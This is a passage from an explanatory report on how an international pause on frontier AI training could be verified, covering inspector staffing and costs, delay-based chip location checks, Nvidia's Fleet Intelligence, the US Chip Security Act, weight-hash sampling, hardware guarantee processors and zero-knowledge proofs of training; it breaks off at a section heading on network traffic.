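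Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring, using electricity data, chip export data and information from cloud companies, with inspections as a backup. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors and rely on them less as technology improves. For a strict compute cap, starting with inspectors is more realistic, because electricity and export data cannot reveal small clusters or show what a known site is computing.

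### How many inspectors

There also seems to be no published estimate of how many inspectors a pause would need, and staffing in other inspection systems varies widely. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, compared with the thirty Americans at Votkinsk. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors worldwide.

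The table applies the first two staffing levels to the 86 large data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026. Its pay figures come from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who give $80,000 to $130,000 a year for an international inspector and $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer working on leading AI models.

| Staffing level | Inspectors for 86 sites | Annual cost at inspectors' pay | Annual cost at AI engineers' pay |
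|---|---|---|---|
| Two per site, as at American nuclear plants | 172 | $14–22 million | $86–516 million |
| Thirty per site, as at Votkinsk | 2,580 | $206–335 million | $1.3–7.7 billion |

Neither precedent is a close match. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants work for their own government and check safety, while the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to watch what left the site. The table also leaves out travel, equipment and office staff. Even so, the most expensive case costs little compared with leaving the world's AI chips idle.

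The number of sites could matter more than the number of inspectors at each. Those 86 sites held less than half of the world's AI compute, which is estimated at 50 million H100-equivalents. If the rest were in sites of 10,000 each, the coalition would have to cover about 2,800 more sites. Two inspectors at each would mean another 5,600 people, which helps explain why the draft requires countries to bring their chips together.

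Recruiting inspectors may be harder than paying for the system. Few people understand large AI systems well enough to notice a suspicious training run, and AI companies can offer them far more than an international organisation normally pays. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses experienced staff because it limits their employment to seven years. Counting chips and checking seals takes less specialised knowledge, so the coalition could reserve its AI experts for examining training runs.

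Automation would also reduce the number of people needed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a working draft from 2026, describes a verification system that would screen millions of computing jobs a day and eliminate manual inspection where possible. Inspectors would mainly carry out random checks to protect the monitoring equipment. The target is for the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a site like New Carlisle, those limits would be $3.5 billion and $350 million. Nobody has yet built such a system at that scale.

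## Chips that report where they are

Between inspections, a chip could help confirm its location by responding to messages over the internet. Researchers developed the idea mainly for export controls, so that the American government could check whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia, for example, was still there. Under a pause, location checks could help keep the chip registry accurate and alert inspectors when a registered chip moved or stopped responding.

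### Distance from delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply to "landmarks", which are trusted servers in known places. In a simple version, a landmark sends the chip a random message, called a challenge, and the chip signs it with its private key, as it would to prove its identity to a registry. The landmark times the reply and uses the delay to calculate the maximum distance to the chip.

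Signals in fibre-optic cables travel about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The formula for the limit is therefore:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

IAPS illustrates this with real internet timings and an imaginary Japanese company that buys a restricted chip. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, the signal takes about 4.7 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. If the company resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes about 24 milliseconds each way, and the limit rises to 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, which gives the authorities a reason to investigate.

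| Chip and landmark | Round trip | Limit at the speed of light in fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, for comparison | 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| Any, for comparison | 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| Tokyo to Osaka | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai to Osaka | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,270 km |

### Why the result is only a rough limit

A circle with a radius of 1,000 km has almost the same area as India. The chip could be anywhere inside it, but is usually much closer to the landmark than the edge is. Tokyo, for example, is only about 400 km from Osaka, less than half the calculated limit.

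Most of the difference comes from the way the internet carries data. Cables do not run in straight lines, and network companies choose routes for commercial as well as technical reasons. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York, 7,500 km away, travelled 11,050 km through several European cities. Messages also wait in queues along the way. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A delay that long gives a limit of more than 35,000 km, which is useless because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its signature also adds 100 km to the limit.

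Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. IAPS says such methods are usually accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. The best recent techniques have a median error below 10 km, but they need many well-placed landmarks.

A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, since the network may have been busy or the owner may have delayed the reply. IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit. A chip passes if it replies in time; otherwise, it might be in a forbidden place. The owner has to provide a connection good enough for the chip to pass.

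The limit can instead be too short if the signal took a faster path than the verifier assumed. Calculating with the speed of light in a vacuum would remove this risk, because no signal can travel faster. But the limit for the chip in Tokyo would then be 1,400 km, which reaches part of north-eastern China, so the chip would fail the check although its owner had done nothing wrong. In IAPS's trials with real timings, chips seemed likely to fail wrongly in this way often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

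A determined owner might be able to distort a chip's measured location. In one study that IAPS cites, attackers moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. In another, false readings from a third of the landmarks moved the apparent position by about 700 km, so the landmarks need protection as well as the chips.

### Country or building

IAPS considers it feasible in the near future to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, using at most several dozen landmarks around the world. Finding the chip's actual location still poses several unsolved problems, especially when the owner wants to deceive the verifier.

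Export controls mostly need the first kind of check. A pause that covers both the United States and China has no forbidden country, so verifiers need to know whether each chip is still in its declared data centre. The round trip between a landmark and a chip would have to take no more than a tenth of a millisecond to show that the chip is within 10 km. Somebody could still move the chip to a warehouse across town and pass this test.

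IAPS thinks that several landmarks around each place of interest might allow checks on individual data centres, especially if the verifier could compare the results with a registry. This would cost more, and a suspected country's security services could interfere with landmarks inside its borders. A less precise check could still show that chips had crossed a continent. A change in a chip's usual response time might also suggest that somebody had moved it, though a new internet route can change the response time too.

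### Why not use satellite positioning

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is far more precise than a delay check, usually to between 3 and 100 metres. But in a delay check the verifier makes the measurement, while a GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it. The verifier therefore has to trust both the signals that reached the receiver and the report.

Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. In 2013, a University of Texas team used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. GPS also requires an antenna and a fairly clear view of the sky, and chips inside a metal rack in a data centre do not have that view. A delay check, which times a chip's reply to a trusted server to limit how far away the chip can be, could probably run on existing AI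 chips after a software update.

A chip could find its position from mobile phone masts and wireless networks, as phones do, with an accuracy of 50 to 500 metres in cities. IAPS considers this method too easily deceived to be used by itself. IAPS would rely on GPS or phone networks only where the chip's owner gains little from cheating and fears being caught.

### Protecting the key

A delay check locates whatever device holds the private key, so a copied key would defeat it. The key has to stay secret for years, even though whoever holds the chip has the strongest reason to extract it and may be a government with its own laboratories.

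IAPS sorts chip owners into three classes. Some, such as large American technology companies, would spend little on cheating and fear discovery. Others would spend a good deal but still want to stay hidden. The most difficult would spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. IAPS puts treaty verification in this last class, where the hardware or software would have to be provably secure. A location check that deters smugglers may therefore be too weak to verify a pause between rival states.

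Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably store the keys and answer challenges. This would help with chips sold before an agreement, but only if their owners installed an update. A hidden chip without the update would not answer, and the verifier would not know it existed.

One alternative is to recognise a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, a prototype that Tee and Happel describe in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but a registry would have to tell millions of chips apart.

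### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The best-known product in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips' health, including performance, temperature and power use. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that the software could also infer a chip's location, starting with the Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation.

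The customer installs a small program on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The service keeps an inventory, raises alerts and checks that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. According to Nvidia, it now supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but its cryptographic identity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can therefore monitor the condition of Hopper's H100 and H200, which make up much of the stock sold before 2025, but cannot verify which chips they are.

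On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The providers could use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, probably less than 1 per cent of the world's AI chips.

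The service is limited as a tool for verifying a pause because Nvidia's customers run the software and the readings go to Nvidia. A rival government would want evidence that did not pass through Nvidia or its customers.

### Trials and costs

There is little evidence from independent trials. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration in which delay checks on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks. No one seems to have published a trial of location checks across a whole data centre whose operator was trying to defeat them.

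In 2024, IAPS estimated that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, quoted in Transformer, is many times higher. It assumes 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is still tiny compared with the price of the chips, and using existing cloud servers could reduce the cost.

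*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough comparison with other methods. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by post, inventory software, GPS and locating chips from their network connections fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

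The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, inspections and delay checks. Feldgoise says in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner, that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. The simulations concern smuggling, where a list of suspicious chips is useful by itself. They don't show that delay checks would be the better choice for a treaty, because inspectors might have to visit the data centres anyway.

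CSET is more reserved about location checks than this result suggests. It expects the checks, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. It recommends following up leads with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. For a pause, the third party would have to be acceptable to both the US and Chinese governments.

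### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have been trying to make location checks compulsory since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced versions of the Chip Security Act. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have to report evidence that anyone had diverted or tampered with the chips.

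Later drafts allowed different methods. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would accept regular audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that kept secure control of the chips, delay checks with a landmark server, or other methods approved by the Commerce Department. An amendment filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in August would give the department a year after the law passed to impose the requirement. The technology would have to be feasible on the day the law took effect, which would rule out waiting for a new generation of chips.

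In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in the smuggling case. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. Both accounts suggest little opposition on the committee.

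Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks, cited several unnamed sources who expected the Senate's version to include it. In mid-November it had not become law and was still being considered for the defence bill, along with two other chip-security bills.

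By then, the argument about whether tracking was feasible had shifted. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do what the bill required. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But two weeks later Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible.

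### Which chips the Act covers

Cotton's bill applies to chips and computers in two export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. These classes include data-centre chips such as the H100. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the controls target such specialised chips, not standard gaming cards.

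That is true of ordinary gaming cards, but the classes depend largely on performance, and the fastest cards can exceed the limit. When the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, Nvidia told investors that they covered the GeForce RTX 4090, then its top gaming card. Unless lawmakers exempt consumer products, the Act could therefore require location checks on a few of the most powerful cards. The requirement would apply only when somebody exported a card or transferred it within a foreign country, so it would not affect a card that an American bought at home.

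The same feature makes the Act much less useful for a pause. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the Act would not cover chips they install in the United States. It also would not cover Huawei's chips or most chips already abroad. But it could lead Nvidia to build and test the technology on a large scale, giving a future coalition a starting point.

### The dispute over back doors

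Nvidia's public slogan on chip security is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets somebody disable it remotely. Either would be dangerous if a hostile government or a criminal learned to use it, because a single flaw could affect hospitals, banks and power companies that use the same chips.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts where a chip will work). The passage would not stop a manufacturer from choosing to install a kill switch.

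The supporters are right that location checks don't technically need a kill switch. A chip can sign a challenge from a landmark server without giving that server any control over the chip. Nvidia made a similar point about its own software. According to a report carried by Vietnam Star, it told CNBC that "there is no kill switch" and that neither Nvidia nor outsiders could use the software to disable chips.

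Still, an owner who accepts location checks today may reasonably fear that stronger controls will be added later through the same security module. IAPS itself suggests that regulators could eventually disable or slow chips that fail a location check, and compares this to printers that reject cartridges from another region. MIRI's draft agreement also lists remote shut-off among the mechanisms a coalition might adopt.

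In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained back doors that could give the United States access. Nvidia strongly denied that they did, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Chinese buyers cannot easily check this, because an American company designs the chips and writes the software that controls them. Under a pause, the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips, whose keys a Chinese company would have installed. Both governments would probably want to examine the code and the hardware before they trusted the chips' replies.

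### Privacy and other objections

A delay check alone reveals only the chip's identity, when it answered and a large area in which it must be. IAPS says the mechanisms it discusses would not allow invasive monitoring, and describes them as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify. But it also asks what oversight would prevent misuse that violates civil liberties, and accepts that more precise locations raise more privacy concerns. They could, for example, reveal where military or commercially sensitive data centres are. Fleet Intelligence collects much more than location, including how heavily customers use their chips.

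Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit the way companies build, install and move chips. Chips legitimately change owners and locations, so a tracking system needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be as well as where it is. CSET would make a single body responsible for this, even when a chip is resold several times.

Supporters reply that location checks could make other restrictions lighter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that owners could use the checks to show that their chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer, which would reduce paperwork. IAPS adds that governments might need fewer bans covering whole countries. Both benefits depend on a government wanting to restrict exports. Winter-Levy, quoted in Transformer, doubts that the US government will care about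 limiting China's access to chips for much longer. A pause would give governments a different reason to want location checks, on their own chips as well as their rivals'.

### Where a chip is and what it does

A chip sends the same reply whether it is idle, serving a chatbot or training a forbidden model. All the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, could answer every challenge correctly while jointly carrying out a forbidden training run.

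IAPS suggests that a large concentration of chips might indicate training and give a rough idea of the model's size. To detect one, the verifier would need to locate chips to within a few kilometres. Even then, a large concentration would be weak evidence of training during a pause, because companies could still legally use large clusters to run existing models.

Chips rented to a developer in another country will also pass every location check. Nvidia says it is applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide, but the rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. A verifier who knew where the chips were and who was renting them would still have to find out how much training the chips had done.

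## Chips that report what they compute

Several proposals for measuring training would have the chip, or a small processor beside it, record the chip's work. Verifiers would need a record that the owner could not fake, and owners would want it to reveal as little as possible about their models and data.

### Fingerprints of model weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a scheme that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme relies on a large model being too big to fit in one chip's memory. During training, each chip holds a slice of the weights and changes it at every step, so the contents of the slice are a trace of the run that produced them.

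The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments so that the owner cannot prepare for them. It would then copy the slice of weights to the owner's storage and compute a hash of the slice, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Changing any weight would change the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from it. The chip would store the hash where the owner cannot alter it, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts.

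The owner keeps a training record for every run, with the settings, the data in training order, and copies of the full weights at intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of this record. Later, an inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, checks for tampering and reads the hashes of weight slices stored on them. For each of these hashes, the owner must produce a training record that accounts for that slice. The verifier then confirms that the record is genuine and uses it to determine how much compute the run used.

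Repeating a whole run to check its record would take as much computing as the run itself. Shavit proposes repeating only a few short stretches, training from one saved copy of the weights to the next and checking that the result nearly matches the saved copy. (Small differences are normal because the hardware does not always round numbers the same way.) The check would run on a small cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks, so the verifier would learn the result without seeing the data. Chips that only serve an existing model should be easier to check, because their weights do not change.

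### How many chips to inspect

One incriminating hash is enough to expose a run, so inspectors need only a sample. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and 950 of them spend a month on a run that has already passed the limit. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 950 will save at least one during the month. That makes about 900 incriminating chips, or 0.9 per cent of the total. The chance that a random sample misses all of them is:

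chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.009)^(number of chips inspected)

With 250 inspections the chance is about 10 per cent, and with 500 it is about 1 per cent.

Shavit counts only hashes from after the run passed the limit, because an earlier hash could come from a legal run. He therefore promises detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, though the verifier can compensate by using a lower limit in its calculations.

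The table gives Shavit's figures for how many inspections are needed each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days. Shavit assumes that a violator gets the full rated speed out of every H100, and so needs fewer chips and is harder to catch.

| Size of run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
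| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | – | 60 | 6,020 |

For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 FLOP. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. MIRI's draft agreement would require more inspectors. With its limit of 10^24 FLOP and a stock of about 50 million H100s, the same calculation gives roughly 1.5 million inspections a year, or about 1,500 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year. That is a large inspectorate, but it would cost little compared with the chips.

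### Doubts about the training record

The sampling is the most secure part of the scheme, but it is much less certain that a verifier could recognise a false training record. Shavit took the method of repeating short stretches of training from "proof of learning", a 2021 technique for showing who trained a model. Other researchers have since produced false records that passed the original test. A state might also spend more on a convincing fake than it had spent on the run. Shavit leaves a secure version of the test as an open problem.

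The owner could give the verifier a hash of the data and settings before training starts, so that the owner could not invent a suitable history afterwards. But in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data during training, so nobody can fix that data in advance. Shavit does not see an obvious solution, and the problem matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

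Firmware also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first and press owners to allow monitoring of more of them over time. Until then, the results would cover only the chips the owner had agreed to include.

The scheme still needs the measures in earlier sections. Inspectors must examine chips for damage, because an owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's protections. They also need a directory of chips to draw the sample from. The scheme excludes personal computers. Shavit considers it ethically unacceptable to police what individuals do on them.

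### What today's chips can prove

Some of the necessary parts already exist. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then send a signed report on its own state. (Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service nevertheless checks identities only on newer chips.)

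The H100 also offers protected execution, which Nvidia sells as Confidential Computing. It keeps code and data in a sealed-off environment that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Cloud customers want this because it protects their data from the cloud company.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were trying to turn these features into a record of training. In EQTY's design, keys in the server's main processor and the AI chip sign a list of the software present at the start, and another key signs all code and data that the operator loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs then has good evidence that a particular program ran on particular data.

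However, such a record covers only what happened inside the protected environment. It makes a declared job hard to misrepresent, but the owner can still run other software without any record. The signatures also do not show whether a program breaks the rule. Somebody still has to read the logs, or both sides have to agree on software to do it.

Scale is another limitation. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server, whereas a large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips. Nvidia had said it would extend the feature in later products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still named the single-server limit as the central limitation in April 2026, but relied on information from a year earlier.

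Nvidia did not claim that the system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in an older protected environment from Intel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates attestation based on commercial products as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no basic research, and rates a version that could withstand a government with the chips in its own laboratory as "requires R&D".

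The same paper argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof. A state could open and alter a few of them, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive, and it is enough if the attempt leaves traces for inspectors to find. A flaw inserted during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because every chip would have it.

Petrie and Aarne think protected execution may be good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They see it as a stopgap for use between rival states, where it would need support from seals, other sensors and intelligence agencies.

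### A second processor that checks the rules

A more ambitious design puts the checking in separate hardware. The short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) outlined the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it for ARIA, a British government research agency.

Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. Its design would be public so every government could examine it. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign statements and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

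To measure a training run, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to the results its chip passes on, stating how many operations went into them. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP to a model. Their processors would add the receipts up to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the verifier would see only the statement "less than 10^24 FLOP". The system must avoid counting the same operations twice or missing computation done elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues think these problems are probably solvable.

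The guarantee processor also needs a way to check that the chip did the work it reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it repeat small random parts of the calculation. They estimate that a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main computing units would be enough.

The device could just report whether a rule is being followed, or it could enforce the rule by blocking any run above the limit. A group of governments could control the rules jointly, and the chip could stop working unless its owner installed an approved update every few months. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such control over the world's computing would have significant potential for abuse. They would reduce the risk by requiring several major states to approve each rule, or by limiting the device to reporting.

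### Whether it would replace registries and inspections

The 2024 memo claims that this technology would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. If every powerful AI chip enforced the rule and nobody could bypass it, governments would have no reason to know where the chips were, which would greatly improve privacy.

The memo gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for demonstrating convincing prototypes. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still put FlexHEG in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures a chip's power use, but it is far from a complete system. By contrast, the 2026 paper rates inspections as deployable now and chip registries as near-term. It also notes that nobody has published an estimate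 of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

Petrie and colleagues, including David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, had already given up the claim a year earlier. They write that nobody could justify complete trust in such a device before it had seen wide use, so early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations. They also expect an international body to register all powerful AI chips and monitor the factories, to prevent anyone from building a secret data centre with chips that lack the device. The original claim might one day hold for a mature system in every AI chip, but a pause planned now cannot rely on it.

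The enclosure is itself a difficult engineering problem. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four products on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for tamper protection. Those products protect small security processors, and it is unclear whether they would stop a state from tampering. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out much more heat.

### How long new hardware takes

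Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began in December 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a similar estimate for chips that count their own operations, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough are in use.

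Both estimates are probably too optimistic for a strict pause. Older chips become less useful for leading models because companies keep buying newer ones in growing numbers. Petrie and Aarne note that replacement would take longer if this growth slowed, as it might under a pause. A violator also would not need to match the leading models, so old H100s would remain a concern as long as they worked.

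Adding devices to existing servers would be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects each server to the others, because data sent between servers already pass through it and another manufacturer can supply a replacement. They think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could have a system ready in two to four years if it proved easy to fit. If not, the world would have to wait for new chips. Their goal of large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction, now looks out of reach.

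New firmware could reach existing chips even sooner, without hardware changes. But an H100 accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so Nvidia would have to cooperate. The protection would also be no stronger than the chip's existing security, and the oldest chips may lack the necessary features.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP without disclosing the model, the data or the method. The proof's security would come from mathematics, so the verifier would not have to trust a chip manufacturer's secret keys.

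The obstacles have been cost and confidentiality. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that earlier proofs of training hid the data and the model but exposed the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

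In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that they expect to be vastly cheaper. It works in three stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the procedure, the data and the initial weights, and declares a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, the chips produce hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. Network taps on the cables between servers independently record hashes of the traffic.
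3. Once these records are fixed, the verifier picks steps at random. The developer repeats them and proves that the results match the hashes, the traffic and the declared procedure. The proof includes a running total of FLOP, which must stay below the declared maximum.

The proof system needs far less computation because it checks only samples of the calculation. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of the steps and the verifier checked 1,000, the chance of missing every false step would be about 1 in 23,000. A single false step would probably escape notice, but one step adds very little to a run. To exceed a compute cap by much, a developer would have to use a larger model, more data or more steps than it had declared, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a direct check for each.

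They estimate that a proof of concept ready for deployment would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and that specialised verification chips would take six to ten years. For a training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, they expect the developer's costs to rise by 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the increase pays for making the chips give exactly the same result each time they repeat a calculation, which they normally do not.

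These figures are projections for a system that nobody has built. The largest overhead is extrapolated from a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, and some common ways of dividing a model among chips would slow training much more until somebody writes new software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the training step that calculates how to adjust the weights. Nobody has done this for a complete language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use, and failure would mean redesigning the whole method.

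The first version would also cover only the pretraining of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. It would leave out much of what leading developers do, including reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and training models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their weights at a time.

Working systems are still far behind this plan. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a paper from November, describes the natural starting point for proofs of training as fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model. It also describes a proof that takes less computation and shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Because this proof covers only the finished model, the computation it needs does not depend on the length of the training run, but it also would not help to check a compute cap.

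### Which methods could show that no training took place

Under a pause, most data centres would declare no large training, so the verifier would need evidence that none took place. Even a perfect proof about one declared run cannot show whether a second run took place on other chips. Only two of these methods could rule out undeclared runs, and only on the chips they cover.

| Method | Use on existing chips | Could it show that no forbidden run took place? |
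|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprints | Possible on some, with new firmware | Yes, with a known probability, if false training records can be detected |
| Attestation and protected execution | Available, with limits on scale | No, it shows only what ran in the protected environment |
| FlexHEG | Only if engineers can retrofit it | Yes, by accounting for all the chips' capacity |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Possible in principle, with network taps | No, it covers only declared runs |

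Shavit's fingerprints work because the owner has to explain every hash an inspector finds, including those from undeclared jobs. FlexHEG would use what Petrie and colleagues call "compute accounting". The receipts for all the work in a data centre would have to add up to its total capacity, and the guarantee processors would confirm when chips were idle. An owner could then prove that none of the capacity had gone into a forbidden run, without revealing details of the permitted work.

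A gap of about 0.1 per cent in the accounts at New Carlisle could hide a forbidden run, so they would have to balance as closely as the entries in a chip registry. Chips with neither mechanism would leave no record.

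## Limiting and recording data-centre network traffic

Chips have to exchange data with other machines, so a verifier can limit or record that traffic even if the chips keep no record of their own work. An interconnect limit caps how much data groups of chips can send each other, which would make large training runs impractically slow but leave most inference unaffected. A network tap records fingerprints of the data so that the verifier can later check whether the traffic came from the declared work. The limit is simpler and reveals less about the owner's business, but a tap can show much more about what the chips were doing.

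### Why training needs more traffic

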